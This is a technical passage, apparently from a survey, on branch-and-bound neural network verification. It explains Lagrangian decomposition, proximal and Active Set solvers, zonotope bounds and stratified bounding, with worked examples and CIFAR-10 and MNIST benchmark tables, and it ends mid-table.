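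In principle, this approach can do better than strong branching, because it can judge a split by the size of the search tree that follows instead of the immediate change in the bounds. After a split with k undecided ReLUs, the penalty is the number of splits the verifier made below that point, divided by 2ᵏ − 1, the most it could have made. This ratio is uninformative when k is large, since with 50 undecided ReLUs, even a million further splits give a penalty of only about one billionth. Swisa and Katz also found that training from scratch brought no overall gain, so they first trained the model to imitate the hand-designed rules. Imitation may therefore account for much of the result.

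One test set contained 180 standard safety queries, and the other contained 3,000 robustness queries on a single network. Training took about two hours and used about 5% of the queries in each set. The learned rule solved more queries than Marabou's hand-designed rules in both sets and reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the rule and the test set. All the rules shared the same first three splits. The networks have only 300 ReLUs, and Swisa and Katz trained a separate model for each test set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on image classifiers or transfer between networks.

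The leading verifiers still seem to rely on hand-designed rules. In July 2026, Davis and colleagues described Filtered Smart Branching as one of the best current branching rules and showed that it can be seen as a form of lookahead. They added deeper lookahead to α,β-CROWN and Marabou, again without a trained model. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), which extends branch and bound beyond ReLUs, also introduces a hand-designed rule.

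Other recent work, including *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), changes the search order and leaves the choice of ReLU to an existing rule. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, to guide the search towards subproblems that are more likely to contain a counterexample. The method adapts to each problem during the search, so it needs no training set.

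Faster bounding probably also made learned branching less attractive. When one linear program took between one and ten seconds, a GNN that could predict the result in a few hundredths of a second was very valuable. A verifier that can bound many subproblems at once on a graphics processor has time to test several candidate splits directly, and it doesn't need a new training set when the images change.

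## Lagrangian decomposition: computing bounds on a GPU

BaBSR solves a linear program for every subproblem, using a general-purpose solver that handles only a few at a time, one per processor core. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020), Bunel, De Palma and colleagues replaced that solver with one that bounds hundreds of subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). The new solver uses the same Planet relaxation but usually stops a little short of the relaxation's exact minimum. De Palma and colleagues extended the theory and the tests in 2021.

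### How multipliers give a lower bound

The method rests on Lagrangian duality, an old technique for getting rid of an awkward constraint. Suppose the task is to minimize f(v) over the points v that satisfy g(v) = 0, and that it would be easy without this condition. Drop the condition, pick any number ρ, and minimize

f(v) + ρ·g(v)

over all points instead. Wherever g(v) = 0, the extra term vanishes and the new function equals f. The new minimum therefore covers all the points that were allowed before, at their old values, plus some others. It can't be higher than the original minimum, so it is a lower bound, whatever ρ is.

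The number ρ is called a multiplier, and q(ρ) is the bound it gives. Some multipliers give much better bounds than others. If the easy problem has its minimum at a point where g(v) is positive, increasing ρ penalizes that violation more and can raise the minimum. The best bound is the maximum of q. Because q is a minimum of functions that are each linear in ρ, it is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. When the original problem is a linear program, the maximum of q equals the program's minimum, so using multipliers doesn't weaken the best bound.

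A solver that improves ρ step by step can stop after any step, because every ρ it reaches gives a valid bound. Stopping early doesn't work for a solver that approaches the minimum from above. In the example network, the point x = 0.5, a = 0.5, b = 0 satisfies every constraint of the Planet relaxation and has y = 0.75, but 0.75 isn't a valid lower bound because the true minimum is 0.25. Gurobi's dual simplex method also produces valid bounds along the way, but Bunel and colleagues point out that each iteration takes a great deal of computation.

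### Cutting the network between layers

Multipliers only help if removing the condition makes the problem easy, so Bunel and colleagues looked for conditions whose removal would split the network into separate layers.

Let zₖ be the inputs of the ReLUs in layer k and hₖ their outputs, with weights Wₖ and biases βₖ. The constraints of the relaxation fall into groups:

- Group 0 requires x to lie in the input set C, and z₁ = W₁x + β₁.
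- Group k requires each pair (zₖ, hₖ) to lie in its ReLU's triangle, and zₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁hₖ + βₖ₊₁.

Neighbouring groups share only one set of variables. Group k − 1 computes zₖ, and group k uses it. The decomposition gives each group its own copy, zₖᴬ for the group that computes the value and zₖᴮ for the group that uses it, and adds the condition that the copies agree. So far this is only a longer way of writing the same problem. The next step drops the agreement conditions and attaches a multiplier to each one:

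q(ρ) = min [ zₙᴬ + Σ ρₖᵀ(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ) ],

where zₙᴬ is the network's output and the sum runs over the hidden layers. Operations researchers call this Lagrangian decomposition, or variable splitting, and Guignard and Kim described it in 1987.

No variable now appears in more than one group, so each group has its own minimization. Within a group, each ReLU also separates from the others. Take one ReLU with input z, output h and multiplier ρ. Its output affects the next layer's copies, whose multipliers charge for it at a rate c, the ReLU's entry in Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁. (For the last layer, the rule is ρₙ = −1.) What remains is to minimize

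ρz − ch

over the triangle. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, and the corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the answer is

min(ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u).

An unambiguous ReLU has a line segment instead of a triangle, with two ends to check. In group 0, each pixel takes the lower or upper end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. A similar formula applies when C is a round ball instead of a box.

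The approach also works for smooth activation functions. For the sigmoid, the smallest convex region around the curve is bounded by straight lines and pieces of the curve. The minimum lies at the end of one of these pieces or at a point where the derivative is zero, and both have closed formulas. The solver needs binary search or a similar method to find where a straight edge touches the curve, but only once, when it sets up the problem.

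### The decomposition on the example network

The example network is y = a − 2b + 0.25, with a = max(x, 0), b = max(x − 0.5, 0) and x between −1 and 1. Let ρ₁ be the multiplier for the input of a and ρ₂ the one for the input of b. The bound is 0.25 plus three separate minima:

- Input: min of −ρ₁x − ρ₂(x − 0.5), which is 0.5ρ₂ − |ρ₁ + ρ₂|
- ReLU a: min(−ρ₁, 0, 1 + ρ₁)
- ReLU b: min(−1.5ρ₂, 0, 0.5ρ₂ − 1)

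With ρ = (0, 0), there is no penalty for disagreement. The input contributes 0, a contributes 0 and b contributes −1, and the bound is −0.75, the same as from interval arithmetic. With ρ = (−0.5, 0.5), they contribute 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and the bound is −0.25. This equals the Planet bound, so no other multipliers can give a better bound.

In the second case, (−1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give the minimum for b, −0.75. Their midpoint is (−0.5, 0.25), which is where the linear program put b at x = 0.

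### Supergradient ascent

Bunel and colleagues give two solvers for finding good multipliers. The simpler one is supergradient ascent, which is gradient ascent adapted to a function with kinks. The function q has a kink wherever a ReLU's best corner changes. Away from the kinks, the slope of q with respect to a multiplier is the disagreement between the two copies attached to it, zᴮ − zᴬ. Each iteration has three steps:

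1. For the current ρ, compute the minimum of every piece and note the values of the copies.
2. Subtract zᴬ from zᴮ for each hidden ReLU.
3. Multiply the differences by a step size α and add them to ρ.

The example starts at ρ = (0, 0) with α = 0.5. Every x is equally good for the input piece, so the solver can take x = 0. It can also put a at (0, 0) and b at (0.5, 0.5). The copies for a agree, while those for b are 0.5 and −0.5, so the disagreements are (0, 1) and ρ moves to (0, 0.5). The best x is now 1. If the solver leaves both ReLUs at the same corners, the disagreements are (−1, 0), and ρ moves to (−0.5, 0.5).

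| ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Input | ReLU a | ReLU b | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.25 |

The last row shows what can happen after a third step of the same size. The solver already had the best multipliers, but with x = 0 and b still at (0.5, 0.5), the copies disagree by (0, 1), so the solver moves away from those multipliers. All four bounds are valid, so a verifier could keep the best one, but the example shows why the steps have to shrink. Bunel and colleagues use Adam, a popular update rule for training networks, and in their standalone tests the step size falls steadily from 0.01 to 0.0001.

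### The proximal method

The second solver avoids having to choose a step size for each move. In every round it looks for new multipliers that raise q but pays a penalty for moving far from the old ones. Working through the algebra turns this penalty into a quadratic term on the disagreements. The solver minimizes

zₙᴬ + Σ ρₖᵀ(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ) + Σ ‖zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ‖²/(2ηₖ)

and then adds (zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ)/ηₖ to each ρₖ. The weight ηₖ controls caution. A large value makes the inner problem easier but allows only small changes to the multipliers.

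The quadratic term ties neighbouring layers together again, so this minimization no longer separates by layer. Bunel and colleagues handle it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current point. This approximation does separate, and the same corner checks as before find its minimum, with ρₖ + (zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ)/ηₖ in place of ρₖ. The solver then moves a fraction γ of the way from the current point to that minimum. Both points satisfy the constraints, so every point between them does too.

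Along this line the function is a quadratic in γ alone, which gives the best fraction in closed form:

γ = gᵀ(v − v̂) / ( ‖Δzₖᴮ‖²/ηₖ + ‖Δzₖ₊₁ᴬ‖²/ηₖ₊₁ ),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here v is the layer's current point, v̂ is the target, g is the gradient at v, and the Δ terms are the changes in the copies between the two. The solver updates one layer at a time so that each layer can use its neighbour's new values. It makes only two passes over the network before changing the multipliers.

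Starting the example from the same point, with ρ = (0, 0), x = 0, a at (0, 0), b at (0.5, 0.5), and η = 1, gives disagreements of (0, 1), so the linear approximation moves x towards 1. The formula gives γ = 1/2, so x stops at 0.5, where the disagreements are (−0.5, 0.5). Moving the ReLU layer's values would not improve the objective. Adding the disagreements to ρ gives (−0.5, 0.5), so one round reaches the best bound, whereas the first supergradient step did not improve the bound at all. This value of η happens to suit the network. With η = 10, the first round would only reach −0.70.

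In the standalone tests, the group raised η from 10 to 500 during the run and added momentum, which carries part of each multiplier update into the next. The proximal method therefore removes one set of step sizes but still needs tuning.

### Forward passes, backward passes and batches

Both solvers spend most of their time computing Wₖ₊₁hₖ + βₖ₊₁, as a network does in a forward pass, and Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁, as training software does when it sends gradients backward. The corner checks add a few multiplications per ReLU. Bunel and colleagues could therefore write the solvers in PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, and use code already optimized for GPUs. For convolutional layers, the solvers call PyTorch's own routines. A general linear-programming solver often has to treat such a layer as an ordinary matrix, which contains a lot of redundancy.

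GPUs are efficient when they apply the same operation to many sets of numbers. Just as training runs a batch of images through the network together, the solvers run a batch of bounding problems together, each with its own multipliers. One batch can hold all the upper and lower bounds for a layer's ReLUs. It can also hold different subproblems of a search, because they share the network's weights and differ only in their intermediate bounds. The group's branch-and-bound experiments ran 200 or 300 subproblems at a time.

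The group still has to compute intermediate bounds layer by layer, and using an iterative solver for all of them takes a lot of computation. It therefore normally computes them with bound propagation and uses the iterative solver only for the output.

### The earlier dual from DeepMind

Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind published a dual solver for the same relaxation in 2018, and Dvijotham and Kohli worked on both methods. The 2018 solver drops more conditions than the decomposition does. It uses one set of multipliers, μ, to penalize violations of the linear layers' equations and another, λ, to penalize ReLU outputs that don't match their inputs. It therefore has two multipliers per ReLU, while the decomposition has one. For a network with 6,244 ReLUs, that means optimizing 12,488 numbers instead of 6,244.

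Both methods have the same best bound, the Planet minimum, because both are duals of the same linear program. Their bounds differ before convergence, and Bunel and colleagues proved that setting ρ = μ always gives a bound at least as high as the one the 2018 method gets from μ and λ.

The proof compares the two methods one ReLU at a time. The decomposition minimizes ρz − ch over the triangle, and the minimum is at a corner, where h really is max(z, 0). Adding and subtracting λ·max(z, 0) therefore changes nothing, and the quantity becomes

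[ρz − λ·max(z, 0)] + [(λ − c)h].

The 2018 method minimizes the two brackets separately. Their minima can't add up to more than the minimum of the sum, because the two minima may occur at different points. They add up to the minimum of the sum if λ = c, since the second bracket is then zero.

In the example, the best multipliers for the decomposition are μ = (−0.5, 0.5). With λ = (−1, 2), which equals c, the 2018 method also gives −0.25. With λ = (−1, 1), it gives −0.75. This bound is looser because b has an input of −1.5 in the first bracket but an output of 0.5 in the second. A ReLU outputs 0 when its input is negative, so this pair is impossible, and the triangle excludes it.

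The decomposition thus amounts to the 2018 dual with λ set to its best value for the current μ. De Palma and colleagues note that Salman and colleagues had already written down this restricted form in a 2019 appendix, without studying its effect on iterative solvers. The theorem compares bounds at the same multipliers, so it doesn't guarantee that the decomposition finds good multipliers sooner. Each step also takes longer. In the group's branch-and-bound tests, 160 supergradient steps on the decomposition took about as long as 260 on the 2018 dual.

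### Starting from bound propagation

The solvers start from multipliers that bound propagation computes in one backward pass. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same upper line as the Wong–Kolter bound, but its lower line need not be parallel to the upper one. The lower line's slope is 1 if u is at least −l, and 0 otherwise.

De Palma and colleagues show that any such method corresponds to one particular ρ. Working backward from the output, let λ be minus the weight that a ReLU's output carries in the final output, as in the BaBSR score. Then

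ρ = sλ if λ is positive, and ρ = tλ if it is negative,

where s = u/(u − l) is the slope of the upper line and t the slope of the lower one. For the layer before, λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀρₖ.

This follows from the corner formula. Since c = λ here, a ReLU with positive λ has corner values sλl, 0 and (s − 1)λu. The first and last both equal uλl/(u − l), or −gλ, where g is the height of the triangle's upper edge at zero input. If λ is negative, the smallest value is 0. Each ambiguous ReLU therefore contributes −g·max(λ, 0), the same term as in the fast bound.

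In the example, λ is −1 for a and 2 for b. The upper line for b has slope 0.25, so ρ₂ = 0.5 for both methods. For a, the Wong–Kolter line has slope 0.5 and gives ρ₁ = −0.5, which happens to be the best choice. CROWN uses slope 1, which gives ρ₁ = −1 and a bound of only −0.75. On trained networks, CROWN usually gives the tighter bound. When the group computes intermediate bounds, it takes the better of the two results at each layer.

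The solvers started from Wong–Kolter multipliers in the 2020 tests and from CROWN's in the 2021 tests. In branch and bound, they can start a new subproblem from its parent's multipliers. A linear-programming solver can also reuse earlier work, but one-pass propagation has no comparable way to do so.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

De Palma and colleagues first tested the solvers without branching. The network had 6,244 ReLUs and the same layers as Lu and Kumar's wide network. They trained it against attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 and computed bounds for changes of up to 12/255. For each test image, they computed an upper bound on the margin between the correct label and each of the nine others. Proving robustness requires a lower bound, but the computation is the same apart from the signs.

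Gurobi solved the relaxation exactly on four CPU cores, and the group measured each gap against its result. It could start each of the nine programs from the solution to the previous one. The other methods ran on one GPU. The group set the iteration counts so that the three iterative solvers took the same average time, and repeated the comparison at three time budgets.

In the paper's plots of times and gaps, interval arithmetic was fastest, but its bounds were very loose. CROWN took about as long as Wong–Kolter and had much smaller gaps on average. The iterative solvers took roughly a thousand times as long as CROWN, but even a few iterations eliminated CROWN's largest gaps. Gurobi was far slower than the iterative solvers. Stopping it after the time needed for 400 proximal iterations made its bounds much worse and saved almost no time.

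The most informative comparison among the iterative solvers is between supergradient ascent on the two duals. Both used Adam with the same step sizes, starting point and running time, so the dual itself should account for the difference. The decomposition gave consistently better bounds. Evaluating the 2018 method's final multipliers in the decomposition also improved the bounds, as the theorem predicts, but less than using the decomposition from the start.

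The proximal method did even better on average, though its gaps varied more between images. On a second network, trained without defence and tested at 5/255, the advantage over the 2018 dual was larger, and that dual's bounds were still loose on some images after 1,040 steps.

The comparison with Gurobi changes both the algorithm and the hardware, since the new method runs on a GPU. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem unfair, but argue that the ability to use a GPU is a large part of the method's advantage. Timings from another group help show where the gain comes from. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) timed the proximal solver against a linear-programming solver on the Planet relaxation.

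| Network | Bounds computed | Proximal solver | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deep | output only | 2.5 s | 4.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | output only | 1.5 s | 6.2 s |
| MNIST, wide | every neuron | 8.3 s | 387 s |
| MNIST, deep | every neuron | 15.4 s | 2,132 s |

For a single output, the proximal solver is two to four times as fast. When it bounds every neuron, it is about 47 times as fast on one network and 138 times on the other, with bounds only slightly worse than the linear program's. Most of the advantage therefore comes from batching. Branch and bound also has many bounds to compute at once, and there the solvers' average verification times are well below Gurobi's.

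### Zonotopes in place of boxes

However long it runs, the decomposition can't beat the Planet bound. Part of the reason is that it uses a separate range [l, u] for each ReLU's input, so the allowed inputs of a layer form a box. Jordan and colleagues replaced the box with a zonotope, the set of points

c + Ey, with every entry of y between −1 and 1,

where c is a centre and the columns of E are directions. A box is the special case in which each direction changes only one coordinate. Other zonotopes can record that two inputs rise and fall together.

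The inputs of a and b in the example are x and x − 0.5. Together they form a zonotope with centre (0, −0.5) and the single direction (1, 1), which is a line segment. Minimizing a − 2b along the segment gives 0, so the bound is 0.25 with both multipliers at zero. This bound is the true minimum, and it proves the property without a split. The example is unusually favourable because this one pair of ReLUs is the whole hidden layer.

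In a larger layer, the corner checks are not enough. Jordan and colleagues prove that minimizing over a whole zonotope is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. Their method, ZonoDual, divides each layer's ReLUs into pairs. A two-dimensional zonotope with m directions has 2m corners, and the minimum lies at a corner, at a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. A GPU can check these candidates quickly. After 1,000 rounds of improving the multipliers, ZonoDual merges pairs in the last layer into groups of 20 and bounds those with a mixed-integer solver. For any fixed multipliers, its bound is at least as tight as the original decomposition's.

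According to the paper's abstract, the method improves on linear programming in both time and tightness. Its bounds are tighter, but whether it is faster depends on the task. To bound a single output, the version with pairs took 10.9 seconds on the deep MNIST network and 7.6 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, longer than the linear program on both. To bound every neuron in the deep MNIST network, it took 52 seconds, compared with 2,132 for the linear program, with the proximal solver supplying the ranges for the hidden layers.

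Jordan and colleagues also compared how many MNIST images each method could prove robust. They ran ZonoDual and the proximal solver themselves and took the figures for CROWN and β-CROWN from the β-CROWN paper. β-CROWN's lead comes partly from branching, since it also splits ReLUs.

| Network | CROWN | Proximal solver | ZonoDual | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 | 16.0% | 19.8% | 28.5% | 69.9% |
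| 8 layers of 100 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.8% | 62.0% |
| 5 layers of 200 | 29.2% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 77.4% |
| 8 layers of 200 | 25.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 73.5% |
| Small convolutional | 15.8% | 16.6% | 52.6% | 72.7% |

Without branching, the proximal solver proved at most four percentage points more than CROWN, so solving the Planet relaxation well is of limited use as a standalone test of robustness. ZonoDual gained a lot on the convolutional network and less elsewhere.

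### Use since 2022

It is unclear whether any current verifier still uses the decomposition in its original form. In 2022, Jordan and colleagues doubted that their extension of it could outperform β-CROWN, which computes bounds fast enough to process millions of subproblems.

Optimizing multipliers remains common. Zhou and colleagues add learned clauses to the relaxation as linear inequalities, give each inequality a multiplier, and compute the bound from the resulting dual. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) derives a rule for passing multipliers backward through the layers and, like the Wong–Kolter bound, uses two parallel lines for each ReLU. *GEAR* (2026), a GPU solver for a wider class of nonlinear problems, cites the 2021 decomposition paper but computes its bounds with linear bound propagation.

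Exact linear programs are still used. *Fit-LRP* (2026) optimizes the final bound exactly on CPUs, for safety properties of cyber-physical systems, and reports beating GPU branch and bound on some of the hardest cases. It leaves combining these final bounds with GPU-computed intermediate bounds to future work.

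## Active Set and Saddle Point: solvers for a tighter relaxation

Lagrangian decomposition already came close to the Planet relaxation's minimum, the best bound any solver can get from that relaxation. OVAL therefore turned to a tighter relaxation that researchers, most of them at Google, had devised. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) introduced two GPU solvers for it, Active Set and Saddle Point.

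### The convex barrier

The Planet triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so a method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only its input and output, can't beat the Planet bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) named this limit and showed that it applies to linear programs, bound propagation and dual solvers. DeepMind had already shown that its 2018 dual has the same limit on ReLU networks, and Salman and colleagues extended that result to other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

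They then measured how much the barrier matters by solving the relaxation exactly, using two linear programs per hidden unit to compute its intermediate bounds. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives the share of MNIST test images that each method failed to prove robust, for two networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and ε = 0.1.

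| | Trained against attacks | Trained with the Wong–Kolter bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wong–Kolter bound | 71.3% | 18.3% |
| Exact Planet bound | 61.6% | 17.2% |
| Mixed-integer verifier, one-hour limit | 34.4% | 14.5% |
| Images an attack could break | 15.9% | 13.4% |

On the network trained against attacks, solving the relaxation exactly helped with about 10% of the images, while the mixed-integer verifier proved at least another 27% robust. The barrier hardly matters for the other network, because its training had already made it easy to verify with this kind of relaxation.

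Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting ReLUs. A tighter relaxation can make some of those splits unnecessary, but each bound then takes longer to compute.

### Relaxing a ReLU together with its inputs

The tighter relaxation comes from Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*. It still handles one ReLU at a time, but includes the weighted sum that feeds it. Take

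h = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0),

with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1. The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so the upper edge of its triangle is h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At the point (1, 0), the true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.5.

The triangle is loose there because it depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, which is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Considering the inputs separately gives tighter bounds. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most x₁, and therefore h ≤ x₁. By the same argument, h ≤ x₂. At (1, 0), the second bound forces h to be 0. The triangle's upper edge is the average of these two bounds, so it is looser wherever x₁ and x₂ differ.

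For a general ReLU with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and bias β, let Lᵢ be the end of xᵢ's range where wᵢxᵢ is smallest and Uᵢ the end where it is largest. As in the mixed-integer encoding, δ is 0 when the ReLU is inactive and 1 when it is active. Every subset I of the inputs gives an inequality:

h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ)) + Σ wᵢUᵢδ + βδ,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest. If δ = 0, the right-hand side is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so it is at least the true output of 0. If δ = 1, it is the ReLU's input with some of the wᵢxᵢ replaced by their largest values, so it can't fall below the true output.

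In the example, the empty set gives h ≤ δ and the full set gives h ≤ x₁ + x₂ − δ, which are the two upper limits of the ordinary encoding. The sets {1} and {2} give the new inequalities h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂. In the network from the earlier sections, ReLUs a and b each have only one input, so the only subsets are the empty and full ones, and this relaxation doesn't improve the bound of −0.25.

Anderson and colleagues proved that the full family gives the tightest convex description of a ReLU and its weighted sum when the inputs range over a box. The improvement over the triangle can be large. For a ReLU applied to the sum of 100 inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1, the triangle allows an output as high as 50 when half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, although the true output is 0.

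The difficulty is that a ReLU with n inputs has 2ⁿ inequalities, and in the smallest of OVAL's CIFAR-10 test networks, each ReLU in the last hidden layer has 1,024 inputs. But a solver can find the most violated inequality at a given point without listing them all. Each input contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ)) if it is in I and wᵢUᵢδ if it isn't, so the solver picks the smaller value for each input. At (1, 0) with δ = 0.5, x₁ would contribute 1 in I and 0.5 outside it, so the solver leaves it out. x₂ would contribute 0 in I and 0.5 outside it, so the solver includes it. The result is I = {2}, which gives the inequality h ≤ x₂.

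This allows a cutting-plane method, which solves the ordinary relaxation, adds the most violated inequalities and solves again. Anderson and colleagues found that the method could speed up Gurobi by orders of magnitude on MNIST networks.

De Palma and colleagues noticed a flaw in the original relaxation. Its limits on each ReLU's input come from interval arithmetic on the layer before, and may be much looser than the intermediate bounds a verifier already has. In a network with two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, the original relaxation gave a lower bound of −1.286, while Planet gave a tighter −1.227. They fixed this by also including the Planet inequalities, with the better intermediate bounds.

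### Active Set

The decomposition that OVAL used for the Planet relaxation doesn't suit the tighter relaxation, because its subproblems would become linear programs with exponentially many constraints. De Palma and colleagues instead attach a multiplier to every inequality and keep only each variable's range as a constraint. Minimizing is then easy, because each hidden variable goes to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound.

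There are still exponentially many multipliers. Active Set leaves nearly all of them at zero and works with a small set that grows as it runs:

1. Improve the multipliers of the Planet inequalities by supergradient ascent.
2. Take the values of x and δ that minimize the current problem, and find each ReLU's most violated inequality at that point.
3. Add multipliers for these inequalities, starting at zero.
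4. Continue the ascent on the larger set, and return to step 2 after a fixed number of iterations.

A small example shows what a new multiplier does. Let y = x₂ − h + 0.25, with h as before. Since h never exceeds x₂, the true minimum of y is 0.25. Multipliers of 0.5 on both h ≤ δ and h ≤ x₁ + x₂ − δ turn the problem into minimizing

x₂ − h + 0.25 + 0.5(h − δ) + 0.5(h − x₁ − x₂ + δ) = (x₂ − x₁)/2 + 0.25.

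The minimum is −0.25, at (1, 0), which is the tightest lower bound the Planet relaxation can give. The variable δ has cancelled out, so the solver may take δ = 0.5. The most violated inequality is then h ≤ x₂. If its multiplier rises to 1 and the other two fall to 0, the expression becomes x₂ − h + 0.25 + (h − x₂) = 0.25. This bound equals the true minimum and proves the property without a split.

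Active Set chooses inequalities greedily. Even with optimal multipliers, the point in step 2 is generally not the solution of the corresponding linear program, so Active Set doesn't run the multipliers to convergence before choosing. Choosing well still matters a lot. When De Palma and colleagues added inequalities at random, the bounds were only slightly better than Planet's.

Memory and time per iteration grow in proportion to the number of inequalities in the set. In the tests without branching, the group allowed at most seven additions. Each iteration also takes longer than on the Planet relaxation, because every added inequality uses only some of a ReLU's weights. In a convolutional layer, the filter then has to change as it slides across the image, which standard GPU routines don't support. The group wrote its own routine, which needs 16 to 64 times less memory and arithmetic than treating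 the layer as an ordinary matrix.

### Saddle Point

Saddle Point can use any number of inequalities without using more memory. The multipliers affect the bound only through a few sums per ReLU, such as the total of all the multipliers on that ReLU, so the solver stores these sums instead of the individual multipliers.

Saddle Point also needs an update that changes few multipliers at a time. Like the proximal method, it uses Frank–Wolfe steps, but its steps move the multipliers towards a corner of the region of allowed values. De Palma and colleagues limit the total of each ReLU's multipliers on its upper inequalities, so at most one of them is nonzero at a corner. That multiplier belongs to the most violated inequality, which the solver finds with the same rule as Active Set. The new sums are a weighted average of the old sums and the corner's sums. In the basic method, the corner's weight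 is 1/(1 + t) at step t, so later steps are smaller.

If the limits on the multipliers exclude the best ones, Saddle Point can't reach the relaxation's best bound. Searching over limits could prevent this but might require running the solver to convergence several times, so the group instead sets the limits from the initial multipliers. Saddle Point's bounds also improve more slowly than Active Set's at first and vary more from image to image.

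### Bounds without branching

De Palma and colleagues compared the solvers on the undefended CIFAR-10 network from the decomposition tests, using 2,567 test images and again ε = 5/255. The main baseline was Gurobi with one added inequality per ReLU. After 600 iterations, Active Set produced better bounds on average than Gurobi in about a twentieth of the time. The GPU accounts for only part of this advantage, since Active Set also produced better bounds in less time on a CPU.

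The comparison with the Planet-based dual solvers used a much smaller time budget. Even 80 iterations of Active Set gave much better bounds than a Planet solver that ran for the same time. Saddle Point rarely helped at this budget. With more time, it nearly matched Active Set, and its average bounds were tighter than Active Set's when it started from a few Active Set iterations.

The gains were smaller on a network trained against adversarial attacks, and smaller still on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. On the MNIST network, Active Set needed 2,500 iterations to match the relative improvement it had reached in 600 on CIFAR-10, and the tighter relaxation was closer to the Planet relaxation.

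### Effects on complete verification

De Palma and colleagues also tested the solvers within branch and bound, on 100 of Lu and Kumar's properties for each of the three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit. All the properties are true. The first four methods in the table use BaBSR's branching. Each cell gives the average time and the share of timeouts.

| | Base (3,172 ReLUs) | Wide (6,244) | Deep (6,756) |
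|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal solver on Planet | 884 s, 22% | 568 s, 13% | 281 s, 5% |
| Active Set without added inequalities | 827 s, 19% | 534 s, 12% | 253 s, 4% |
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 422 s, 7% | 170 s, 3% | 227 s, 2% |
| Gurobi with added inequalities | 949 s, 15% | 762 s, 6% | 800 s, 2% |
| Mixed-integer solver with added inequalities | 3,228 s, 82% | 2,501 s, 64% | 3,339 s, 91% |
| ERAN | 806 s, 5% | 632 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |

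Active Set was the fastest on average, but ERAN solved slightly more properties on the base and deep networks. ERAN's times come from a competition run on a different machine, without a GPU.

Active Set without its added inequalities is a solver for the Planet relaxation, so comparing this version with the full one shows most directly what the tighter relaxation contributes. Dividing the average time by the average number of subproblems gives a rough time per subproblem.

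| Effect of the added inequalities | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in subproblems | 7.2 times | 19 times | 4.1 times |
| Increase in time per subproblem | 3.7 times | 6.1 times | 3.6 times |
| Overall speed-up | 2.0 times | 3.1 times | 1.1 times |

On the deep network, the extra time per subproblem nearly cancelled the gain from the tighter relaxation. For Gurobi with added inequalities, the extra time outweighed the gain. Of the BaBSR methods, it examined the fewest subproblems on every network, but on the base network each one took about 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.045 for Active Set.

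### Stratified bounding

Computing tight bounds wastes time on easy subproblems, so De Palma and colleagues use two solvers in the same search and switch to the slower one only on hard subproblems. They call this stratified bounding.

The verifier decides by estimating how many subproblems remain. Let ℓ be the parent's lower bound with the fast solver, and let i be the average rise in the bound per split so far. The bound needs about −ℓ/i more levels of splitting to reach zero, and a full tree of that depth contains

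2^(−ℓ/i + 1) − 1

subproblems. For the tight solver, the verifier adds to ℓ the difference between the two solvers' bounds on the original problem. If the ratio of the two tree sizes exceeds the ratio of the solvers' costs, it uses the tight solver for that subproblem and everything below it.

Suppose ℓ = −0.6, and the tight solver raises the bound by 0.3 but takes five times as long as the fast solver. If each split raises the bound by 0.1, the estimates are 127 subproblems with the fast solver and 15 with the tight one. The ratio is 8.5, which is more than five, so the verifier switches to the tight solver. If each split raises the bound by 0.3, the estimates are 7 and 3, a ratio of only 2.3, so it keeps the fast solver. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every branch has the same depth and that the gap between the solvers stays constant throughout the search.

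Stratification reduced Active Set's average time from 422 to 415 seconds on the base network, from 170 to 163 on the wide one and from 227 to 200 on the deep one. So most of the improvement over Planet came from the tighter bounds.

### When tighter bounds repay their cost

The group also varied how long the tight solver ran within the stratified search.

| Tight solver | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
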